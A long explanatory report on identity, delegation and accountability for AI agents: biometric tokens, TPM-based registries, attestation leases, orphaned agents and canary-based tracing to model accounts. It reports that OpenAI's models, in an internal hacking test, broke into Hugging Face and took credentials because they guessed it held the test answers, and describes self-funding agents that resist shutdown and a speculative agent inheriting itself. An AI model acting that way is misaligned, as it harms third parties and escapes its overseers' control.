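Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, try to make it hard for anyone to deny having authorised an agent. In their system, BIND, the user's face is part of the delegation token. Software turns a new photo of the user into a string of bits and combines it with the agent's identifier and the limits of the task:

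```
granting:  token = bits from new photo XOR Encode(agent and limits)
checking:  Decode(token XOR bits from stored photo) = agent and limits
```

Applying XOR twice with the same bits restores the original data. Two photos of one person never produce identical bits, so the encoding adds spare information that can repair a limited number of differences, around 14% in the best version. A stranger's face differs too much, so the check fails. The actual token also contains the user's encrypted identity and a hash that confirms a correct result.

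The best version recognised 96% of genuine matches on one set of face photos and accepted no false ones. On a second set it recognised 93%, with a false match rate of 0.12%, and on a third it recognised 89%, with no false matches. A service would therefore need another way to help the 4% to 11% of genuine users it turned away.

BIND provides evidence of who granted the authority, but not of who operates the agent later. The identity provider checks the token against the stored record of the user's face, so the user does not have to be present when the agent acts. If the hospital's agent passed to a billing company, a token from last week would still open and correctly identify the patient. The billing company could not create a new grant without the patient's face, which is an improvement over a key that it could take over. A time limit in the token would stop the old grant from lasting indefinitely.

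The protection is awkward when an agent brings in other agents during a task, because each one needs a new token from the user. Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring a new token only for critical tasks. They leave a rigorous security analysis for future work. Their basic design stores the user's facial data without encryption, though they say other methods could protect it. Theft of this data would be more serious than theft of a password, because the user can change a password but not their face.

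### Standards work in November 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, when much of its work on agents was still at the proposal stage. One session covered how to trace what agents do and on whose authority. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had requested a session on this in May, but the IETF declined it on 6 July. The November session was a preliminary meeting, not a working group meeting. The IETF set aside 40 minutes to discuss the scope and charter of a possible group and excluded presentations of draft solutions.

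*Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft behind the proposal, aims to let an auditor reconstruct the whole chain from what the user wanted to what the agents did, including delegations that change along the way. With such records, an auditor could see at which step €120 became €9,000. In an email to the OAuth working group, Mirja and Henk, who proposed the session, said the auditing work would probably depend on that group's work on delegation, so it may have to wait for other standards.

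Better tracing could also expose the people behind the agents. Flanagan worries that services could link one person's activities in different parts of their life. For example, the instructions to a flight-booking agent might reveal a medical condition and a job interview that the traveller wants to hide from an employer.

Several proposals cover delegation. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, describes two unrelated proposals, both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. AIMS was still unadopted in August but had become part of the WIMSE working group's work by early December. The OAuth group met online in September, with more meetings planned for October, to discuss whether its older assumptions still suit agents. Flanagan points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*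 (2026) that discussing a proposal there does not make it a standard.

Delegation between organisations remains especially difficult. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that engineers designed the existing mechanisms for a single organisation's systems and few hops. The hospital and insurer in the experiment would already fall outside those conditions.

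*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft whose other authors include engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, addresses a narrower problem. A platform that hosts agents would vouch for each one under an identifier that it never reuses. An outside service could then accept a new agent without an administrator setting it up first. Because identifiers are never reused, a new agent would not inherit an old one's permissions, but an agent that passed to another customer of the same platform could presumably keep its identifier. The draft covers agents that act for themselves and leaves access on behalf of a user to other standards.

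## Tying identity to hardware or to running code

An owner can easily hand over an ordinary private key, so some designers tie an agent's identity to a particular chip or to the exact program the agent runs. Both approaches make it harder to secretly copy an agent's identity, but an owner can still sell the machine with the chip and program inside.

### Security chips and attestation

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component in many computers that uses private keys without releasing them. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique key and signs a certificate for that key, so outsiders can check that the chip is genuine.

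The chip can also provide evidence about the computer's software. As the computer starts, each program sends the chip a hash of the next program before running it. The chip combines each hash with the value it already holds:

```
new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)
quote     = Sign(chip's signing key, final value and nonce)
```

Software can add to this value but cannot set it to a chosen number. To check the machine, a verifier sends a nonce, a random number used once, and the chip returns a signed "quote" that includes it. The nonce stops the machine from reusing an old quote. The verifier then compares the value with those of approved software. Trusted execution environments, which ERC-7857 can use during a sale, give similar evidence about a single program.

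A quote covers only what the machine loaded. If an attacker later takes over an approved program through a bug, the program's hash stays the same. Rented cloud servers often have a virtual TPM, which the cloud company's software provides, so the verifier has to trust that company as well.

### A registry based on chips

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes a registry that gives each agent a permanent number and links it to a chip. The structure resembles the domain name system: competing companies called registrars enrol agents, and a registry operator keeps the central database. In the May 2026 version, an agent on a machine with a TPM enrols as follows:

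1. The agent sends the registrar the chip's certificate and the public half of a new signing key.
2. The registrar checks the certificate and asks the registry whether the chip already belongs to another agent.
3. The registrar encrypts a secret that the chip can open only if it also holds the new signing key.
4. The agent returns the secret, and the registrar links the signing key to the agent's number.

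The agent then receives access tokens that work only with the key in the chip and last about five minutes. A thief who copied these tokens, as the attackers did with Drift's, could not use them from another machine. Malware on the agent's own machine could still use the chip to sign, and Drake leaves that problem to other security tools.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless the author replaces it. Drake published a revision in October 2026, and the May version expired on 24 November. In May, Drake's service, 1id.com, had just over 20 test identities, and the shared global registry was not yet operating.

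### When the machine is sold, repaired or replaced

The "Identity Transfer" section of the May draft covers a change of registrar. The agent signs a request with its enrolled chip, the new registrar takes over the record, and the agent keeps its number. This is like moving a domain name to a new registrar without changing its owner.

Drake calls the identity non-transferable because nobody can move the key out of the chip. But an owner can sell the machine, and the buyer can then sign as the agent without telling the registry. The operator's email address is an optional field, and the public lookup must not show it. A customer who looked up the agent would see the same number, registrar and enrolment date before and after the sale.

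| Event | What the May draft requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the machine | Nothing | The buyer can sign as the agent |
| Repair that leaves the chip in place | Nothing | The identity continues |
| Chip fails, and the owner has enrolled a backup device | The owner signs with the backup and enrols a new chip | The identity continues, and the registrar disables the old chip |
| Chip fails, and there is no backup | No recovery is possible | The owner loses the identity for good |
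| Agent moves to a buyer's machine | The seller signs with the old chip to add the buyer's | The identity continues on the new machine |
| Retirement of the agent | The registrar disables the chip | The chip can never serve another agent in that registry |

A seller who kept an enrolled USB security key as a backup could presumably use the recovery procedure to enrol a new machine and have the registrar disable the one they had sold. Before paying, the buyer should have the registrar disable every device not included in the sale.

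The permanent link between chip and agent also affects people who buy only the hardware. A firm that buys a used server cannot enrol the server's chip for its own agent, even if the seller has retired the old agent, so it would need another device, such as a USB security key. This restriction stops owners from escaping a bad record by registering the same chip again, though they can still buy a new chip.

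An owner can go further and permanently lock an identity to one chip. A buyer would then have to take the machine to get the identity. But if the chip fails, the identity is lost, so Drake recommends several devices for systems such as medical robots.

The registry is more useful for robots than for software agents. A hospital that buys a used robot could check who made it and whether anyone had swapped its hardware. Drake also wants people in shared buildings to be able to identify the party responsible for each robot without relying on that party's word, but an optional email address does not make that possible.

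In the October revision, Drake makes explicit that an agent's identity persists independently of its operators and hardware, so keeping the same number through a sale is intentional.

### Checking the program at every step

Drake's registry identifies a machine and leaves the software to separate checks. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, instead has a public blockchain check an agent's program each time it acts. The agent is a tiny neural network on a test version of the Solana blockchain. It has only 416 weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and they all come from its private key:

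```
weights     = HKDF(private key)
fingerprint = H(weights)
```

HKDF is a standard function that expands a key into a longer string of random-looking data. At registration, the operator publishes the fingerprint with a zero-knowledge proof that the weights and the public key come from the same private key. For each later step, the operator submits a signature and a proof that the agent's program ran correctly. The blockchain accepts the step only if:

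- the proof comes from the approved program;
- the weights match the registered fingerprint;
- the step starts from the last accepted state;
- the signature matches the agent's key.

If the operator runs a different program and signs its output with the genuine key, the signature is valid, but the blockchain rejects the step because it accepts proofs only from a program with a particular fingerprint. If the operator runs the approved program with different weights, the proof is valid but the weights' hash doesn't match.

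Suzuki tested several attacks while holding the agent's own keys. The blockchain rejected an old proof, a signature from the wrong key, a signature on the wrong message, a missing signature and a set of swapped weights. When two valid next steps arrived together, it accepted one and rejected the other. Suzuki did not script a test with a different program but argues that the proof system makes this attack infeasible. The argument is convincing if the proof system, its one-time setup and the surrounding software are all sound.

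The operator can't change how the network responds, but still has a lot of control. The private key is stored unencrypted on one computer, and anyone who copies it gains the agent's full authority. The operator can also stop the agent and, in the basic version, choose its inputs. An extension requires a designated source to sign the inputs, which shows where they came from but not whether they are harmless.

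In a sale, this design could leave the buyer worse off than an ordinary key would. The buyer needs only the 32-byte private key and can compute the weights from it. But the design has no way to replace a compromised key, so a seller who keeps a copy can still act as the agent. If the buyer and seller both submit a next step, the blockchain accepts whichever arrives first. This prevents conflicting histories but does not show which party is acting.

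The agent completed 166 steps over 2.36 days without a rejection. Each proof took about 39 seconds on a graphics card, and Suzuki acknowledges that for such a small network, publishing the weights and letting others repeat the calculation would be more efficient. The network is also untrained, with random weights. A useful model could have a registered fingerprint instead of deriving its weights from a key, but Suzuki expects proving time to grow roughly in proportion to the amount of computation. A language model with billions of weights is probably far too large for this method at present.

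### A service swapped after approval

Hardware attestation is a more practical way to check large programs, but a service can change after it passes the check. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for remote tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

In one example, an agent has permission to update ticket T-17 in a company's support system. It holds a valid OAuth token and chooses the right tool. But before the request arrives, the provider may revert to an insecure version of the service or route the request through an undeclared third party. The token remains valid because it authorizes the agent to access the service but doesn't specify which program will handle the request.

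Ding and colleagues add a short-lived permission, called a lease, for each risky call:

1. The agent's host software sets limits on the call, such as "update ticket T-17".
2. A verifier checks recent evidence about the program that will handle the call.
3. An issuer combines the result with the OAuth permission and the limits, and ties the lease to the sender's key.
4. A gate in front of the tool checks the sender, the program, the age of the evidence and the limits. Only then does the tool run.

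The complete system blocked all 190 attack attempts, which consisted of 19 scenarios repeated ten times. The researchers then removed parts of it to see which attacks would succeed:

| Part removed | Successful attacks out of 190 | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing |
| Proof of the sender's key | 20 | Replayed tokens and leases used by another client |
| Limit on the age of the evidence | 20 | Changes after the check and reused results |
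| Attestation and the match to the running program | 30 | Compromised, substituted or mismatched services |
| Limits on onward connections | 30 | Undeclared third parties, among others |
| Receipts for important actions | 40 | Missing, forged or altered receipts |

When the gate accepted evidence up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every attempt to exploit the gap between check and use. It blocked 60% with a limit of 500 milliseconds and none with a limit of 5 seconds. The exact figures depend on the delays in the test, but a service that passes a check in the morning could clearly be running different code by the afternoon.

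The system added little delay. In a separate test, 95% of normal calls finished within 15.34 milliseconds, compared with 12.20 milliseconds under OAuth alone, an increase of about 26%. But the main tests used simulated attestation on local machines, and real hardware checks would probably take longer. The researchers also wrote the attacks themselves, so the perfect blocking rate is weak evidence about attacks they did not think of.

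Leases would reveal a new operator who replaced the service without approval, but not necessarily one who bought its provider. The provider controls the gate and decides which versions of the service are acceptable, so the buyer could approve a changed version. Each lease includes the version number of the provider's policy, so a careful customer might notice if the policy changed.

### Combining code, behaviour, keys and ownership

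*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a framework from October 2026, combines four kinds of evidence in an agent's record: a hash of its model, measurements of its behaviour, a public key, and the owner's identity with any permissions the owner has granted. The paper proves that an impersonator has a negligible chance of being accepted as a registered agent, but the proof applies only to attackers who don't have that agent's private key.

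The proof considers two possible attacks. An attacker can claim AgentX's identifier, which requires forging a signature. Or the attacker can sign under their own identifier, which the registry will correctly trace to them. A person who bought, borrowed or stole AgentX's key needs neither attack:

```
signature check with AgentX's public key = valid
registry lookup of AgentX's identifier   = AgentX
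```

This does not meet the paper's definition of impersonation, which requires the identifier to lead to a different agent. The theorem is correct for outsiders without the key, but it does not cover a key that has been sold or shared.

The model hash does not fill this gap. The owner keeps the weights private after registration, so a verifier cannot recalculate the hash while the agent is running. The framework also leaves out trusted hardware so that it can work on more machines. The hash therefore identifies the model that was registered but does not prove that the same model is running now.

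The framework uses behaviour as indirect evidence instead. In the paper's constructed example, AgentX normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alert if the response time moves by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so 280 milliseconds triggers an alert but 230 does not. A new operator who kept the same model and server might not change the response time. An honest owner who moved to a slower server could also trigger a false alarm. Monitoring more kinds of behaviour would make a swapped model harder to hide.

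If Alice, the owner in the example, sells AgentX without updating the ownership record, she remains the responsible party on record and can still cancel the permissions she granted. Trades above $10,000 wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, and a cancellation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so Alice has roughly nine minutes to stop a large trade after the agent submits it. This protects her if the buyer misuses the agent, but it also lets her interfere with an honest buyer's trades.

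The paper acknowledges that identifying the responsible owner does not make that owner pay. If the owner uses a pseudonym, the system can recover only the money they locked up in advance, and recovering more requires a court or another outside authority.

### The same program under a new operator

Even if the flour mill from the earlier example required a fresh attestation with every order, the catering firm that bought the bakery's agent could pass each check by leaving the program unchanged. The mill would know which software prepared the order, but not who chose the amount, who would profit from the flour or who is responsible for the debt.

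Attestation can cover some of the agent's inputs. If the agent's standing instructions are part of the measured software, any change to them changes the hash. This would reveal a buyer who changed them to make the agent ignore its spending limits. But the mill can't approve every daily request in advance, and the caterer could order nine tonnes without altering the standing instructions. Blocking all new instructions would prevent this, but might also leave nobody able to correct the agent.

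Profit is harder to trace. The measured settings could include the bank account that receives the agent's earnings, so a new account number would show up as a change. The caterer could avoid this by taking over the bakery's account, or by leaving the account alone and arranging for the bakery to pass on the money. The chip does not record private agreements between the two firms.

Putting the operator's name in the measured settings has a similar weakness. If the caterer leaves the bakery's name there, the attestation will still confirm that the file is unchanged, even though the name is out of date. To establish who is responsible now, the mill needs a recent statement from a company that accepts responsibility for the agent's orders, and a way to confirm that the statement came from someone entitled to make it. Attestation is still useful alongside such a statement because it lets the mill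 check that the statement covers the software actually running.

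## Agents whose owner dies, leaves or disappears

An agent can keep working with the same credentials after the person responsible for it resigns, dies or stops answering messages. When the bakery sold its agent, the mill could find out who the buyer was and ask that firm to accept responsibility, but in these cases there is no buyer. In a company, the employer is still accountable for the agent, but perhaps nobody there knows what it does. On a blockchain, an agent may have its own money and keys, and there may be no employer to ask.

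### When the responsible employee leaves

Agent ID, the identity system for agents in Microsoft's account and access management service, Entra, separates technical control of an agent from accountability for it. An "owner" in this system is an administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials, not the party with legal title to it. A "sponsor" is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Every new agent must have a sponsor, but an owner is optional. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the employee usually becomes the sponsor.

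A sponsor can disable or delete the agent and change its sponsors, but cannot change its credentials. According to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks a change Microsoft made to its documentation in September, a sponsor also cannot switch a disabled agent back on, so an owner or administrator has to do it. A sponsor can therefore stop an agent easily, but may have to wait for one of them to restart it if the sponsor stopped the wrong one.

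Microsoft's documents differ on whether an agent automatically gets a new sponsor when its sponsor leaves the company. The general guide to managing agents says Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says the same, but adds that nobody tells the manager unless the company has set up certain workflows. The agent keeps all its permissions in the meantime. Elsewhere, Microsoft lists the transfer as a task that an administrator can add to a workflow for departing staff, which suggests that it might not happen otherwise.

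Simform, a software company, treats the last description as accurate. It adds that the task works only if the departing employee's record names a manager, and that Microsoft documents no alternative if that field is blank. In its example, a finance manager builds an agent that reconciles accounts and later resigns. Her manager had already left and nobody had updated her record, so the agent keeps running under the name of a former employee. A company can check how its system behaves by creating a test sponsor with no manager and then removing that account.

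Even a successful transfer may only update the record, naming a new sponsor who never agreed to the job. Suppose the finance agent starts moving money between unfamiliar accounts. The security team looks up the sponsor and calls the manager, who has never heard of the agent and can't say whether this is normal.

Naming a group as sponsor makes an agent less dependent on one employee. Entra allows up to 100 sponsors per agent, including at most five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's powers. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that the company restricted which kinds of group qualify so that administrators can quickly and reliably find out who is responsible for an agent. Because a group can have many members, a team would still need to decide who responds in an emergency.

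### Reviews, expiry and the busy agent

In Entra, an administrator can also grant an agent permissions through an "access package" that expires. Before it does, the sponsor gets a notice and can request an extension, which needs a new approval, or let the package lapse. If the sponsor has gone and nobody reads the notice, the access should end by itself. This works only for permissions that the company granted this way.

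Regular checks on whether anyone still wants an agent are newer. In May, Microsoft (2026) told customers that sponsors could periodically confirm that their agents were still wanted, but that companies had to manage these checks by hand. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party tracker of Microsoft's documentation, has since listed preview policies that require reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, with a grace period before enforcement. Another preview policy notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455.

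An inactivity rule removes forgotten agents that have stopped working, but the finance agent runs every night and would never trigger it. Microsoft (2026) described rules in March that can flag an agent with no owner, but such a check might also miss the finance agent because the owner field may still contain a former employee's name. Reconfirmation is a better check for a busy agent because somebody has to respond. However, a manager with 60 agents to confirm may approve them all without reviewing them.

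### Spore.fun

An ordinary agent usually stops running some time after its owner dies, leaves or disappears, because the owner was paying for its model and server. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes a type of agent that can keep running because it pays its own bills from its own cryptocurrency wallet. Its private keys stay in sealed hardware, where its creator can't reach them. In interviews, founders and developers said they wanted such agents for reasons that included privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership. Supporters also trust an agent more if no human operator can manipulate it, though this makes the agent harder to stop.

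Spore.fun, which opened on 25 December 2024, is a working example. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out sealed computing, built it as an experiment in artificial evolution. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied it through blockchain records, two interviews with its developers and 17,214 posts by the original agent. Each agent went through the following cycle:

1. It issued its own cryptocurrency token and created an account on X, where it promoted the token.
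2. It paid for its computing from the money it raised.
3. If its token reached a total valuation of $500,000, it could produce new agents with slightly altered settings.
4. If it missed that target within a set period, such as 14 days, its program shut it down and the leftover money went into a shared fund.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports two offspring per successful parent. Hu and Rong counted 13 descendants over four further generations, and by 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held about $114,000, enough to pay for a lot of computing without an owner's help. But the money came from people speculating on a token, so it is weak evidence that an agent can support itself by useful work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) nonetheless argues that agents may soon be able to sustain themselves without people.

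Phala advertises Spore.fun's agents as evolving without human intervention, but the developers intervened several times. Automated traders were buying up each new token the moment it appeared, so the developers rewrote the launch procedure to let later generations survive. They also had a kill switch that could end any agent. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive the people they serve, is therefore wrong to cite Spore.fun as a case in which no human can stop the agents.

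X also had some control over the agents. It capped posts at 2,400 a day, required a verified phone number for accounts using its developer tools, and could suspend accounts it considered manipulative. Sealed hardware protected the agents' keys from their makers but did not give the agents any right to an X account.

Spore.fun's developers were still around to give interviews, so the project does not show what happens when everyone responsible has gone. If they disappeared, the kill switch would be useless unless they had given someone else access to it. An agent with $114,000 could then go on trading and posting until the money ran out or an outside company cut it off.

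### The Agent Inheritance Protocol

In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine rules for agents whose owner dies, leaves or disappears. The paper is speculative design, which uses an invented object to explore a possible future. Here the object is ERC-42424, a fictional Ethereum standard dated 20 February 2035 and published on a website that imitates the official one. Hu and Fangting report no observed cases of an owner dying or an agent being inherited. They found the weaknesses in their standard by playing both its designers and its attackers, with language models as partners.

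The fictional standard is based on the premise that a blockchain cannot distinguish a dead owner from one who is asleep. An agent that runs out of money only freezes, and anyone can revive it years later by paying into its wallet. The standard therefore requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. It borrows from ERC-7878, a real proposal that lets a token owner record a will and name executors. The tokens pass to the heir after an obituary is announced and a waiting period ends. Unlike most inherited property, an agent can keep spending money during the wait.

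Under ERC-42424, a registry first records proof that the owner has died. The named heir then has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does nothing, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a commons with its own governance. The agent keeps its ERC-8004 number and its reputation, so an heir, like a buyer, would receive a good record that somebody else had earned.

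Proof of death is the first target for attack. An attacker could steal the agent by bribing witnesses to declare a living owner dead, which would trigger the transfer. Someone who already had the owner's keys could block reports of a real death to keep collecting the agent's profits. Hu and Fangting worry most that automatic transfer on death would give an heir, or anyone who could pose as one, a reason to kill the owner. Ordinary wills create the same motive, but a court can withhold an inheritance from a murderer, while an automatic contract would pay out unless someone had added a way to stop it.

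In response, Hu and Fangting require several independent witnesses who each put up money. They also delay the transfer and let the supposedly dead owner cancel it by proving they are alive. These changes make a false declaration more expensive and easier to reverse. They help much less if the owner cannot produce the proof because they are in a coma or have lost the key.

**The heir** has to be human, or an agent could name a second wallet of its own and inherit itself. In the paper's final attack, an agent does this with forged papers and hired people who pass the identity checks. The attack is incomplete, because the standard lets only the current owner name an heir. An agent that controlled its daily wallet but not the owner's key would first have to get that key or trick the owner into signing.

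**The community vote** depends on the same identity checks. A criminal, or the agent itself, could set up an empty organisation and register it as the community in charge. A genuine vote might not be much better, because most voters would know nothing about what the agent did, who had owned it or who the candidates were.

Hu and Fangting acknowledge that agents on an open blockchain could ignore the standard, and they leave open what happens if an heir refuses. Inheriting the token also might not give the heir control of the agent. Under the real ERC-8004, a transfer clears the agent's registered wallet, but a program in sealed hardware would still have its keys and money. The heir would own the agent's record but be unable to stop the agent, unless its developer had built it to obey whoever holds the token.

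### If the owner is only unreachable

Most owners who stop answering are still alive. Suppose a bookseller runs an agent that can spend up to €2,000 a week on stock. She has an accident and is in hospital for six weeks without her phone. The table compares four rules for this case, assuming that nobody else checks the agent's orders.

| Rule | If she has died | If she returns after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
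| Automatic reassignment to her assistant | The shop stays open, but the assistant may not know about the agent | The agent may have spent €12,000 in the assistant's name, and she has to take control back |
| Suspension until someone accepts responsibility | The agent stays off if nobody wants it | The shop may have gone six weeks without new stock |
| Expiry unless she renews every 30 days | The agent stops within 30 days | It stopped while she was away, after spending up to about €8,600 |
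| Transfer to an heir after proof of death | The heir takes over once the proof is accepted | With no false report, the agent may have spent €12,000; with one, she may have lost it |

Automatic reassignment suits a company, where the manager already has some authority over the work and can reverse a mistake. For a private owner, it gives a stranger or a relative access to her money because she missed some messages. Suspension protects the money better but can harm customers. If the agent had already taken payment for 30 books, it would need to be able to finish or refund those orders while its other spending was frozen.

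With expiry, the main choice is how often the owner has to renew. Suppose she renews on the last day of each period, and an unexpected absence starts at a random time. If N is the renewal period in days, G the grace period after a missed renewal and A the length of the absence, then:

```
chance that a temporary absence stops the agent = (A − G) / N   (at least 0, at most 1)
average time it runs after she vanishes for good = N / 2 + G
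longest time it runs after she vanishes for good = N + G
```

For an absence of two weeks, this gives:

| Renewal period | Grace period | Chance of an unwanted stop | Average time running alone | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | 100% | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | None | 47% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 14 days | 0% | 29 days | 44 days |
| 90 days | None | 16% | 45 days | 90 days |

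Monthly renewal with two weeks' grace is better than quarterly renewal on every measure in the table, though the owner has to renew three times as often. She could also set a lower spending limit for the grace period, so that the extra two weeks cost less if she never comes back.

Renewal is a good way to detect a missing owner, but it is poor at detecting a secret change of operator. If renewal requires only a signature, whoever bought or stole the renewal key can renew on time for years. The key also has to stay out of the agent's reach, or the agent could renew itself.

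To prepare for an absence that may be temporary, the bookseller would do better to name a deputy who can pause the agent, restart it and settle existing orders, but cannot sell it or withdraw its money. Pausing the agent is urgent and easy to reverse, while a permanent transfer can usually wait for a death certificate and an executor. If the deputy is also unreachable, the agent still stops at expiry.

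An agent in sealed hardware needs these rules before it starts, because its owner may not be able to add them later. Its makers could, for example, program the hardware to release the agent's credentials on a set date. A timed release returns control even if nobody proves a death. However, everyone who depends on the agent's independence needs to know the date, and the makers need to decide in advance who will receive the credentials if they are no longer there.

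## Tracing an agent's actions to a model account

The victim of a harmful agent may have only a record of what the agent did, without a credential to check or an owner to contact. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing that record to the account behind the agent's AI model. Many of the most capable agents use a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which logs each call to the model under a customer's account. The method needs that company's help but does not need the agent's operator to cooperate.

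### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack but did not know which model the attacker used. It could not tell whether this was a hosted model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run.

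The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills, because they guessed that the site might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI later published a technical report that explains how the two companies made the connection:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
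| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacts Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack |
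| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Chocron and colleagues use the incident to show that the victim and the model's vendor can each hold half the evidence. The companies' accounts support this, although Hugging Face's evidence did include the name of an OpenAI server. The companies made the connection only after OpenAI got in touch about the stolen credentials. Those credentials were distinctive strings that both companies could find in their own records, and Chocron and colleagues' method deliberately creates such a string.

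The incident is an unusual test case because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so a search limited to customer accounts would have missed its internal tests. Finding the source doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the agent. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious network activity to an earlier run of the same test, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.

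### How a trace works

The vendor hosts the model and logs the time, content and account of each call. In the setting Chocron and colleagues describe, the operator holds the account. The victim reports the harm to an authority that has an arrangement with the vendor, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority can see what the agent does but not its calls to the model. The vendor, which logs those calls, can't see their effects in the outside world.

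Suppose an agent floods a hotel with booking requests, and the hotel complains to the messaging platform's abuse team:

1. The abuse team gives the hotel a reply to send that contains an unusual booking reference, such as HB-7Q2-LARK.
2. It notes that the agent received the reply at 14:03.
3. It asks each participating vendor to search its calls from 14:01 to 14:05 for the reference.
4. A vendor that finds a match can warn or suspend the account itself, or give the abuse team a ranked list of candidates.

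The abuse team does not need to know which model the agent uses, because it can ask every participating vendor.

When an agent does not accept messages, the authority has to predict where it will go next and leave the signal there, for instance in a file on a server that the agent is likely to search. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the trace fails, but this does not implicate anyone else.

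### Exact text and meaning

Chocron and colleagues call the planted signal a canary. The simplest canary is an exact piece of text, like the booking reference. A vendor can search for it quickly, and a long random code is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session by chance. When nothing filtered the text first, the researchers recovered every reference code they placed in conversations and every random identifier they planted in server responses.

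Ordinary software can alter or remove an exact code before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, and a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising a page. The researchers tested 30 kinds of visible placement on web pages. In each of the best eight, the code survived more than 60% of the time, even when another language model had extracted the page's content.

A meaning-based signal is a property of the content, such as a caller's anger or a web page's style, so it can survive a summary or translation. The vendor detects it with a classifier, a program trained to recognise such properties. Plenty of innocent callers are angry, so the authority uses a combination. It randomly draws a secret set K of k properties from a longer list, and works them into what the agent will read. The vendor reports a match if it finds at least m of them:

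```
number of properties from K found in the session ≥ m
```

If the list has 30 properties and k is 5, there are 142,506 possible sets. With m = 3, the trace still works if the agent's software removes two of the five properties. A higher m reduces false matches but misses more of the sessions the authority is looking for.

### Test results

Chocron and colleagues tested synthetic conversations of twelve messages each, web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, and hacking exercises in which an agent had to find a hidden piece of text on 15 purpose-built websites.

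| | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | 200,000 conversations | 10,000 pages for adding signals | 15 challenges |
| Unmarked sessions or pages used to measure false matches | 180,000 | About 200,000 | 150 |
| Properties on the list | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Main rule | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Detection rate | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| False-match rate | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |
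| Stricter rule | 6 of 9 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Detection rate under the stricter rule | 79.0% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| False-match rate under the stricter rule | 0.20% | 0.23% | 1.80% |

The result for hacking exercises is the least certain. Its main detection rate comes from only 28 marked sessions, 27 of which the method found. The researchers also chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed. In both the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made detection easier. The researchers ran all the tests on their own data, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a vendor's real logs.

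Even false-match rates this low can produce many false matches at a large vendor, which may have millions of sessions running at once. If a million sessions were active during the search window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 15,000 false matches, and the stricter rule for conversations would still produce 2,000. The real number could be lower, because many sessions would be about unrelated topics, such as programming. But no one could review a list this long by hand, so meaning-based signals probably need a second source of evidence.

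One option is to repeat the trace with a new secret set and keep only the accounts that match both times. If the errors were independent, the number of false matches would fall from 15,000 to 225 (1,000,000 × 0.015²), and the right account would still appear in both lists about 93% of the time. In practice, busy accounts would be more likely to match by accident both times, and the agent might be gone before the second attempt.

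### Operators who try to avoid a trace

An operator can filter or rewrite what an agent reads before it reaches the model. Such changes easily remove exact codes, so Chocron and colleagues recommend these codes only when the operator is not trying to hide. Meaning-based signals were more robust to general rewording, with detection falling to 83.1% for conversations, 92.9% for hacking exercises and 96.2% for web pages.

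When the simulated operator knew the full list of properties but not the secret set, detection fell to 19.2% for conversations and 71.4% for hacking exercises. It was still 93.9% for web pages, which repeat the same information in many places. Using more signals helped, and the researchers still detected 84.7% of conversations with nine signals in each.

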